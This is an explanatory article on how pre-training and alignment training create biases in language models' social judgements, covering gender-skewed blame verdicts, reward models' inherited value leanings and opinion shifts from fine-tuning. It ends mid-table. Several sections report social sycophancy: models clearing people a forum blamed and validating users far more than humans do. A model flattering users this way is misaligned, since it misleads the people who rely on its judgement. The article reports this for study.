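# Biases from pre-training and alignment in large language models, and their effect on social judgement

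## What is a social judgement by a language model, and what makes it biased?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). People use chatbots, which run on these models, to look up facts and write code, but also to get opinions about other people, such as whether a friend behaved badly or what a job applicant is like, and about which of two values matters more. Researchers ask models similar questions under controlled conditions, often using questionnaires that psychologists wrote for humans, and find the answers lean in consistent directions. A social judgement task is any task in which a model assesses a person, a relationship, an action towards others or itself. A bias is a systematic departure from a stated reference point, so a finding of bias depends on which reference point the researcher chooses.

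In a post on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers vote on who was at fault, the poster's partner wanted to take a degree and live close to campus. The poster refused to move because rent would go up, the partner would borrow more, and the degree would probably never pay for either. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution*, gave this story to four models: GPT-5 mini, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-32B and a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. All four cleared the poster when he was a man with a boyfriend, but three of them blamed him when the boyfriend was changed to a girlfriend and everything else stayed the same. Llama called his finances a reasonable ground for staying put in the boyfriend version, but faulted him for putting them ahead of his partner's educational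 goals in the girlfriend version.

Besides favouring one gender, such an answer can favour the person asking. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave forum posts to eight models from 2023 to 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On average, the models cleared 42% of the posters whom the forum had blamed. One of those posters had left bags of trash on a tree branch in a park without bins, and GPT-4o called their intention to clean up "commendable".

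Wording also affects a model's verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 forum posts and gave them to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, about as many as change when the same question is repeated. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%. Changing the question format had an even larger effect. Only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three formats, one of which gave the story with no instructions. Some of that difference probably comes from labelling, since two human annotators who sorted the free-form replies into five kinds of verdict agreed on only 66.1% of them.

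These leanings can add up or cancel out. In the university quarrel, a lean towards the person asking would favour the poster, while a lean towards women counts against him. We can't tell from the verdict alone how much each leaning affected it.

### How a model is made, and where a bias can get in

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one such process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly crawled text, then on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, followed by a shorter stage on long documents. The result is a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human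 Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Llama 3.1 405B was given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began.

Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate example answers. People or other models then compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers can train a reward model on those choices to score answers, then use reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead raises the probability of the preferred answers relative to the rejected ones without a separate reward model. Many recent models also go through reinforcement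 learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code. A common method is GRPO, which samples a group of answers and reinforces those that earn more reward than the rest of the group. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order.

Any of these steps can introduce a bias, starting with the text. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two older base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on the other's example answers, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. Models with the same base had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same example answers. Example answers are still a plausible source of bias, because people wrote many of them and people reason in biased ways.

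Raters' preferences are another source of bias. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, with 1,604 participants, on how people respond when they discuss personal disputes with a model. Participants given a flattering model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. If developers train on ratings like these, the next model will flatter more. Cheng and colleagues found that existing preference datasets reward flattering answers.

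Bias can also enter through the reward model's starting weights, the numbers it contains before it is trained on any preferences, though people tend to overlook this. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of that model's biases survive the training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. For a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". Pre-training can therefore shape the final assistant twice, through its own base model and through the base model of the reward model that scored its answers.

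The training stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the second stage of base-model training. Comparing a base model with its finished assistant therefore does not fully separate the effects of raw text from those of alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

### Four kinds of task

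*Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews several hundred studies and sorts those on personality, broadly defined, by psychological concept (traits, values, morality and attitudes). For questions of bias, sorting by what the model assesses is more useful, because that determines what its answer can be checked against.

Sometimes the model describes itself, usually by filling in a personality questionnaire. Ye and colleagues report that the more advanced models in their review tend to score as open, extraverted, agreeable and emotionally stable. It is hard to say what would make such a self-description wrong. A person's self-description can be contradicted by their friends, and the nearest equivalent for a model is its behaviour in other tasks.

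Rating another person is easier to check, because researchers can compare the model's estimates with human ratings. The model reads a profile or a piece of someone's writing and estimates that person's traits, or how likeable or trustworthy they are. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) makes this comparison using written personas. It also checks whether ratings agree across models and across repeated runs of the same model, since models from different developers can give different ratings even when each one's answers look sensible.

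A model can also express values, for instance by rating how much power, security or benevolence matters. The most widely used theory of values is by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In its terms, the models that Ye and colleagues review tend to favour universalism and benevolence over power and achievement. Researchers can compare a model's values with those reported in population surveys, but they have to choose which population to use.

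In the university quarrel, the task is to judge how people treated each other. A reader might hope for a right answer, and the forum's votes usually serve as a substitute for one.

### Traits, scales and reverse-keyed items

Much of the evidence on the first two tasks comes from questionnaires about the Big Five, the five traits most used in personality psychology. They are openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (self-control and diligence), extraversion (sociability and boldness), agreeableness (kindness and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and irritation). Psychologists identified them by looking at which descriptions tend to apply to the same people.

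The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) includes a free questionnaire of fifty short statements, ten for each of five traits. Respondents rate each statement on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". For a statement such as "Am the life of the party", the answers count towards extraversion from 1 for "Very Inaccurate" to 5 for "Very Accurate". "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed, which means that agreement indicates less extraversion, so "Very Accurate" counts as 1 and "Very Inaccurate" as 5. Each trait's score is the sum of its ten item scores and ranges from 10 to 50, with a midpoint of 30.

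Reverse keying encourages respondents to attend to what each statement means, and it limits the distortion in scores when they don't. Suppose a respondent ticks "Very Accurate" for all fifty items. Extraversion has five items keyed each way, so the score is 5 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 30, exactly the midpoint. The other scales are not balanced. Intellect, this questionnaire's name for openness, has seven ordinary items and three reversed ones, which gives 38. Emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, has two ordinary items and eight reversed ones, which gives 18. These scores suggest a bright and rather anxious person, but they come entirely from a habit of agreeing. Researchers call such a habit a response bias, and it is harder to distinguish from a trait when the respondent is a model.

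Respondents to these questionnaires are told to compare themselves with people of their own sex and roughly their own age, but a model has neither a sex nor an age. IPIP also advises that the order of the items and the number of response options matter little, but that advice is about humans and may not hold for models. The verdicts that van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected changed a great deal with the format of the question, and a model's self-ratings may be no steadier.

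### Biased compared with what?

Human behaviour is one reference point for measuring a model's bias. Cheng and colleagues compared model and human replies to 3,027 personal questions, such as how to stop overthinking when a friend doesn't text back. The models offered emotional validation in 76% of their replies and the humans in 22%, so by this standard the models lean heavily towards validation.

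A neutral control prompt provides a baseline for measuring bias without human responses. To test for anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number, Itzhak and colleagues asked models what share of a budget to allocate. In the treatment version, they first asked whether the share should be more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. A score near zero means that the number had no systematic effect. However, someone has to decide what counts as neutral. *SyPS* (2026), a study of how sensitive flattery is to phrasing, points out that real users rarely describe a situation neutrally, because they sound confident or upset, or want reassurance. Answers to a neutral prompt are therefore a good baseline, even though they poorly represent how a model responds in ordinary use.

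A matched case changes one detail and keeps the rest the same. Sharma and colleagues rewrote each of 11,270 forum posts in four versions, with a man or a woman as the poster and a man or a woman as the other party. Changing one person's gender changed between 5.2% (Llama) and 19.1% (Qwen) of verdicts. Between 64% and 73% of those changes favoured the woman; an even-handed model would favour her in about half. The design works only if the rewriting changes gender and nothing else, but in a check of 50 rewrites, only 92% conveyed the poster's intended gender.

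The same ratings can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the following example with invented numbers shows. A model rates the poster's blame in three quarrels from 1 to 5. Each quarrel has three versions, in which the partner is a man, a woman, or of unstated gender. A panel of people rates the same versions.

| Partner in the quarrel | Model's three ratings | Model's average | Human average |
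|---|---|---|---|
| A man | 1, 2, 3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A woman | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Gender left out | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The model's bias is zero in every row when measured against the human benchmark, but one point when measured against the matched case, because the model blames the poster more for the same conduct when the partner is a woman. The matched pair alone can't show which of the two ratings moved, but the control version can. Here the model treats a woman just as it treats a partner of unstated gender, so the difference comes from leniency towards people who wrong men. If the model had given every poster a 1, the matched test would have shown no bias, while the human benchmark would have shown that the model was far too forgiving.

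Researchers switch between reference points, sometimes under the same test name. The early version of ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' test for social sycophancy (excessive protection of the user's self-image), counted a response as sycophantic when the model cleared someone the forum had blamed. The version in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives the model each side of a conflict in turn and counts how often it clears both. This version doesn't depend on the forum's votes, but clearing both sides can be correct, since in some quarrels nobody did wrong, and the forum has a label for these. Rates from the two versions aren't comparable. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) adds that whether comforting or deferential behaviour is warranted depends on the context, so any such test includes a judgement about good conduct.

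### Agreement with people is not fairness

Human-likeness, meaning how well a model predicts what people do in experiments, is a good goal for a model that simulates survey respondents, but it is a different standard from fairness or correctness. For example, people tend to evaluate women more favourably than men, a well-studied bias on which Sharma and colleagues trace the research back to 1994. A model that matched people perfectly would have this bias too, as in the table.

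In *Errors and Mistakes*, Funder (1987) objected to the gloomy conclusions that other psychologists drew from laboratory studies of people's social judgement. He argued that an error in those studies is a departure from some model of how judgement ought to work, which is not the same as a mistake. Similarly, when a language model clears a poster whom the forum blamed, its judgement departs from the forum's, but that does not show that the judgement is mistaken.

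The forum seems plainly right about the trash on the tree. Its verdicts carry less authority in other cases, because Cheng and colleagues took the top comment under each post as correct. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which presents a training method against flattery, cautions that its results show less sycophancy relative to chosen targets but don't establish what the best reply to a user would be. Sharma and colleagues kept only posts on which at least 70% of the forum agreed, which removes many hard cases but not the prejudices that voters share.

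## Which biases does a model carry over from pre-training?

Fine-tuned models often show stronger cognitive biases than their base models. Fine-tuning may create these biases, or it may only bring out tendencies that the base model already had but rarely expressed, since a base model hardly answers questions at all. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can't settle this, because the biases would increase either way. Itzhak and colleagues therefore swapped the fine-tuning data between two base models, a design they call cross-tuning.

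### Swapping the example answers

The usual fine-tuned version of OLMo-7B was trained on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and an assistant. The usual fine-tuned version of T5-11B, called Flan-T5, was trained on Flan, which contains more than a thousand language tasks in a single-question format. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each base model on both datasets, using three random seeds for each combination, which produced twelve models. The seeds set the order of the examples and the starting values of the newly added weights. If biases come from the fine-tuning examples, an OLMo and a T5 that were both fine-tuned on Flan should have similar biases, whereas if biases come from pre-training, the OLMo models should resemble each other whichever dataset they were fine-tuned on.

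The researchers chose OLMo and T5 because their fine-tuned versions leaned in opposite directions on some tests. One test measures belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, the original fine-tuned OLMo scored −0.32 and Flan-T5 scored 0.50, while both base models scored close to zero. When each base model was fine-tuned on the other's data, OLMo averaged −0.23 and T5 averaged 0.08. Both scores kept their original signs, though T5's is too small to distinguish from zero by the paper's threshold of 0.088.

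Thirty of the 32 biases come from a benchmark of business decisions, with 200 scenarios per bias. Itzhak and colleagues listed each model's 32 scores in what they call a bias vector and measured the distances between vectors. They also made a longer vector with 6,000 entries, one for each scenario. They then grouped the models by base model or by fine-tuning data to see which grouping put similar models together. The silhouette score measures this by comparing a model's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near zero means the grouping explains very little.

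| How the models are grouped | OLMo and T5, 32 scores | OLMo and T5, 6,000 scores | Llama 2 and Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |
| By fine-tuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 | 0.089 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Grouping by base model does at least as well as a standard clustering algorithm (k-means) using only the scores. Grouping by fine-tuning data beats chance on the longer lists but not reliably on the shorter ones. So the base model matters more, but the groups overlap a good deal, as the low silhouette of 0.104 shows. On the 32 scores, models with different base models were about 12% further apart than models with the same one, compared with about 4% for fine-tuning data.

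The pattern is the same in the last column, a check on six models that other groups built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations. This is weak statistical evidence, because six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best possible split would occur by chance one time in ten.

Bias scores varied a lot with the random seed used in fine-tuning. In three runs that differed only in seed, OLMo tuned on its own data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are. Accuracy on a general knowledge test barely changed. Averaging over three seeds helps somewhat, but the direction that most seeds agreed on matched the original fully tuned model for only about 60% of the biases. A published bias score from a single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence about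 the data used in that run.

There are other reasons for caution. To save computing power, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Both choices could make the effect of fine-tuning look smaller than it is, though the Llama and Mistral models were fully fine-tuned, which partly addresses this concern. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in pre-training text, so "pre-training" here means everything about the base model. Both are small and old, and none of the twelve models went through preference training. Only a few of the 32 biases are social, such as favouring one's own group, and the scores for stereotyping were mostly near zero.

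### Stereotypes over the course of training

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested social stereotypes directly at more than 780 saved points in the training of open models. One of its tests has 1,677 pairs of sentences, such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length. In OLMo 2 1B, this score rose from 46% before any training to 58% after 20,000 steps. The steep part of the rise ended within the first 7% of pre-training. SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning changed the overall score very little.

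The likely reason is that stereotypes are also patterns of word use. Yahia and colleagues counted how often the words in each pair appear near each other in samples of the pre-training text. Where the text associated a group more closely with the stereotyped word, the model tended to favour the stereotyped sentence, and this correlation was already reliable by step 2,000. These associations are hard to filter out because a model picks them up as it learns which words go together. Among 25 models with different mixes of training text, leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to even on two benchmarks, but it raised the race scores on one and lowered them on the other.

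Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three model families. They scrambled a model's representation of the group word, which weakened the model's stereotyped preference, then restored the original activity one location at a time to see where the preference returned. Activity copied from the base model restored the preference in the fine-tuned model about as well as the fine-tuned model's own activity did, and copying in the other direction also worked. Post-training seems to have left the mechanism behind the preference mostly in place.

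These tests measure which sentence a model assigns a higher probability, and a model can assign a stereotype a high probability without using it to answer a question. Yahia and colleagues also tried a question-answering test, but the smaller models favoured particular answer letters so strongly that the scores were of little use. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning can also change the level of a bias while preserving its pattern. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.98 between the biases of base models and those of their fine-tuned versions, even though fine-tuning partly reduced the biases. A correlation that high means that the ordering survived, but every score could still have shifted a lot. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found such a shift in Olmo 3 7B. They asked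 for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the worker's gender. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If the base model wrote about women half the time, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76%. Yet the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. Part of the increase after SFT may come from the prompt, since the base model had to continue an opening sentence while the later versions received an instruction.

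Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7% in the SFT data, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too little to explain the shift. So post-training can change a social bias considerably even when researchers cannot identify the examples responsible. Studies disagree about whether base models already show biases triggered by a hint in the prompt. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow such hints, while Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that most base models do so in plain text.

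### "Love", "Freedom" and the reward model

Pre-training can also influence alignment through the reward model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, developers often start with a language model that has been through SFT and add a final layer that outputs one number, the reward. The usual assumption in training it on preferences, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference in reward:

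P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

Two answers with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance. Training adjusts the weights until these chances fit the recorded choices. But any set of comparisons covers a tiny fraction of possible answers, and the rewards for the rest depend heavily on what the model had learned before this training.

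*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simple way to see what a reward model favours. The researchers gave the model a prompt that calls for a one-word answer and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the reply, about 256,000 tokens for models built on Gemma and 128,000 for those built on Llama 3. This exhaustive token search needs no sampling and can't miss a high-scoring one-token answer.

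The study compared ten reward models from the top of a public leaderboard, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. The base model explained some of the differences between the rankings they produced, but the evidence at that stage was weak. In a regression that included base model, developer, size and leaderboard position, leaderboard position accounted for nearly all the similarity between models. The three highest-placed models were all built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma, so with only ten models it is hard to separate the effect of the base model from that of leaderboard position.

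In a follow-up, Christian and colleagues measured the difference more carefully. They used 54 prompts, half about the best or greatest thing and half about the worst, and two sets of words from psychology. Agency words concern a person's own goals and abilities ("success", "skills"), while communion words concern relationships ("friends", "love"). For the "best" prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. For the "worst" prompts, both differences reversed. If the reward models had simply given certain words high scores, they would have ranked those words high for both kinds of prompt.

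The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations, which is usually considered medium. The difference is easier to see in the ten highest-scoring tokens, which included on average five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models. The Llama-based models therefore lean towards agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, since their top tokens still include more communion words than agency words.

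Results for a second word list, covering five moral themes, were less consistent. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as answers to "best" and lower as answers to "worst", as one would expect if they valued care more. But they ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher on both kinds of prompt. Those differences may reflect how readily a model gives these words high scores more than what it treats as good.

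To find where the difference came from, Christian and colleagues examined the underlying language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They measured the probability each model gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. The same difference appeared in the fine-tuned versions and in the purely pre-trained ones, which had not learned from any preference data.

Other features of a reward model probably come from the preference data. In their 2025 search, Christian and colleagues found that words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", were among the lowest-scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. They suggest that such words appear disproportionately in answers that raters reject as unsafe, so the reward model learns to penalise the words themselves.

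### From reward to probability

A reward model affects users only through the language model that trains on its scores. Developers want that model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from where it started, because the reward model is reliable only for text like the text it has seen. They therefore subtract a penalty for drift. For a given prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives to answer y, p₁(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The aim is to choose p₁ to maximise

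average of r(y) − (1/β) × KL(p₁ ‖ p₀)

where both terms use the new probabilities p₁. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(p₁(y)/p₀(y)), which is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two models separate. A large β means a weak penalty. Christian and colleagues call p₀ the base model, but in practice it has usually been through SFT.

The solution takes only a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the best p₁ it can't help to move a little probability from one answer to another. This requires r(y) − (1/β) × log(p₁(y)/p₀(y)) to have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

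p₁(y) = p₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The tuned model is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. An answer that was four times as likely as another at the start keeps that advantage unless the rewards overcome it, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero however high its reward. Actual training only approximates this solution.

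Suppose the starting model answers "Love" with probability 0.40 and "Freedom" with probability 0.10, and β is 1. The two become equally likely if the reward for "Freedom" exceeds the reward for "Love" by ln(0.40/0.10) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The table shows what happens for different reward gaps if every other answer has the same reward as "Love". The second column uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the gap into the share of people who would prefer "Freedom" to "Love".

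| Reward gap in favour of "Freedom" | People preferring "Freedom" | "Love" after training | "Freedom" after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.24 | 0.45 |

With a gap of 1, nearly three quarters of people prefer "Freedom", but the tuned model still says "Love" more often. The two words become equally likely only when 80% of people prefer "Freedom", which is a gap of 1.39. This assumes that the reward model has learned people's preferences perfectly. If it instead inherited a bias of 0.5 towards "Love" from its own base model, it would score a true gap of 1.39 as 0.89, and the tuned model would say "Love" about 1.65 times as often as "Freedom". The two effects of pre-training add up here because both favour "Love".

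A reward model and the assistant it trains can carry different biases if they come from different model families. A Llama-based reward model, for example, would push a Gemma-based assistant towards "Freedom", away from the assistant's own starting point. A developer who uses one family for both roles does not get this correction. Similarly, *One Bias After Another* (2026) argues that a reward model biased towards its base model's writing style may over-reward an assistant that shares that style, whatever the quality of its answers. DPO aims for the same optimum without a reward model, so only the influence of the assistant's starting model, p₀, remains.

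### Reading a reward off two models

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = (1/β) × log(p₁(y)/p₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

In the third row of the table, log(p₁/p₀) is about 1.12 for "Freedom" and −0.26 for "Love". The difference is 1.39, the reward gap that produced those probabilities. (Readers who check the sources will find β in different places. Rafailov and colleagues use β for the weight of the penalty itself, which turns every β here into 1/β. Christian and colleagues give the penalty a weight of 1/β, as here, but then print β in the implicit reward where 1/β follows.)

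The algebra doesn't require one model to have been trained from the other. For almost any two models, we can calculate the reward that would turn the first into the second, called the implicit reward. Christian and colleagues did this for Gemma and Llama, looking for the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. The raw log ratio gave poor results because a token that is a million times less likely in one model than in the other gets an extreme score, even if neither model would ever produce it. They therefore multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models. To check this method, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The weighted score ranked all ten at the top.

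The score ranked "Freedom" first out of some 85,000 tokens when applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and "Love" second to last, ahead of only a piece of text formatting. Christian and colleagues then compared fine-tuned Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 models from 2 to 27 billion. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally widened with size, so the difference is unlikely to be specific to small models. But the comparison used only one question, about the greatest thing ever, and Meta and Google had already put these models through their own alignment training.

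### How much preference data it takes

The ten reward models on the leaderboard differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same data and settings for both. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed for roughly the first third of training and then stayed constant. As expected, the Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "marriages" and "families" higher.

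Christian and colleagues trained further pairs of models on between 13,000 and 106,000 preferences from another collection. The difference between Gemma and Llama shrank with more data and had largely disappeared at around 100,000 preferences. The source of the data mattered little.

That figure doesn't apply to other cases. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma one, and its gap from Llama remained at the largest amount of data tried. Gaps also persisted between Gemma- and Llama-based reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 preferences. That group used a method meant to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with LoRA, so full training might remove the difference sooner.

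All of these results concern single words and the scores that reward models give them. Christian and colleagues didn't train assistants with their reward models, so the last step, from a biased reward to a biased assistant, is inferred from the formula.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained the assistants they tested on a social task. In the task, someone has baked a cake and asks how it tasted, and the speaker privately gives it between one and five stars. The assistant picks what the speaker would say from eight options, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers used a statistical model of polite speech to estimate, from many such choices, how much weight the answers give to being informative, to being kind, and to how the speaker comes across.

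Murthy and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on one of two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Under every combination, the Qwen models gave more weight to information than the Llama models did. As expected, training on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on information in both families, and training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data led to more weight on kindness. The datasets shifted both families but did not make them converge, and most of the change happened in the first quarter of training.

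This matches what happened inside the reward models, with two qualifications. Murthy and colleagues began with the fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama, so the lasting difference includes whatever each company's own post-training had added. There was also one exception, the balance between honesty and kindness that a speaker wants to be seen to strike. It ended up at about the same value in all four models trained with PPO, perhaps partly because a single reward model, itself built on Llama 3, scored all their answers. Under DPO, the families stayed apart.

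## How does alignment training change the opinions and values a model expresses?

Post-training can change a model's answers about immigration or abortion even when nobody intended it to. The examples used to teach a model to follow instructions contain opinions, and so do some of the comparisons in preference data. How much those opinions affect the finished model depends on the training method, the mix of data, and what the model learned in earlier stages.

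### Opinions in ordinary training data

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. At regular intervals, the researchers asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as whether to stop immigration. The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

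The choice of SFT data strongly affected the opinions the model expressed. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and a chatbot, while Alpaca consists of machine-written instructions and answers. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, and nearly all of this change occurred in the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca barely changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 15 points. These shifts match the stances most common in each dataset. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72% in WildChat are neutral and 67% in Alpaca are supportive, though both datasets are meant to teach instruction following.

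Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training with two popular datasets and concluded that it changed the models' values very little, but their figures are more mixed. After training on UltraFeedback, the probability of a supportive answer about climate change rose by only 1 point with DPO, but by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, a method related to DPO that stops widening the gap between two answers once the preferred one is far enough ahead. The 27-point change is larger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration. Ordinary preference data may usually affect values less than SFT data does, but the difference is less consistent than they concluded.

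Training on these datasets should have only a small effect, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in length, tone or style, and seldom in the position they take. To test the effect of answers that do differ in position, the researchers had another model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts. With the supportive answers marked as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15, while PPO had no effect. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition. The researchers attribute PPO's result to its penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes.

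### Mixing two groups' opinions

In that experiment the preferred answers were all on one side, whereas real training data contain a mixture. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the mixture in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They took multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, which draws on Pew Research Center surveys of US adults, and kept those on which two groups' most common answers fall on opposite sides of the scale. This left 200 questions that divide Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divide college graduates from people with at most a high-school education, and 104 that divide evangelical Protestants from everyone else. They wrote 25 rewordings of each question in one half of the set for training and held back the other half for testing.

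For each pair of groups, the researchers made eleven versions of the training data, raising the share of answers from the first group from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The questions and the number of examples stayed the same. When the Democratic share is 70%, for example, SFT trains the model on the Democrats' most common answer in 70% of the examples. DPO uses pairs containing both groups' answers, and the Democratic answer is preferred in 70% of them. In GRPO, the model gives eight answers to a question, and a random draw with a 70% chance of favouring the Democrats decides which group's answer earns the reward.

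Liu and colleagues trained three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. All three went through SFT first, because without it they picked the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions, whatever the options were. The study compared five training paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. In the main comparison, the last stage used an uneven training mixture and every earlier stage used a balanced one.

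They scored each model by how often its answers matched each group's most common answer. If n₁ answers match the first group and n₂ match the second, then

agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

A score of 0.5 means that the model matches both groups equally often, and answers that match neither group don't count. The amplification score measures how much further the agreement is from 0.5 than the mixture p was:

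amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

Suppose the mixture is 0.7, a 70 to 30 Democratic majority in the data, and the trained model matches the Democrats on 170 questions and the Republicans on 30. Its agreement with the Democrats is 170/200 = 0.85, so its amplification is 0.85 − 0.70 = 0.15. With zero amplification, the answers would still favor one group, because they would reproduce the imbalance in the data.

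### Which methods exaggerate a majority

The table shows amplification for models that answer directly, averaged over the three models, the three pairs of groups and the eight uneven mixtures between 10% and 90%.

| Training path | Questions covered in training | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.17 | −0.07 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 0.09 | −0.08 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 0.04 | −0.10 |
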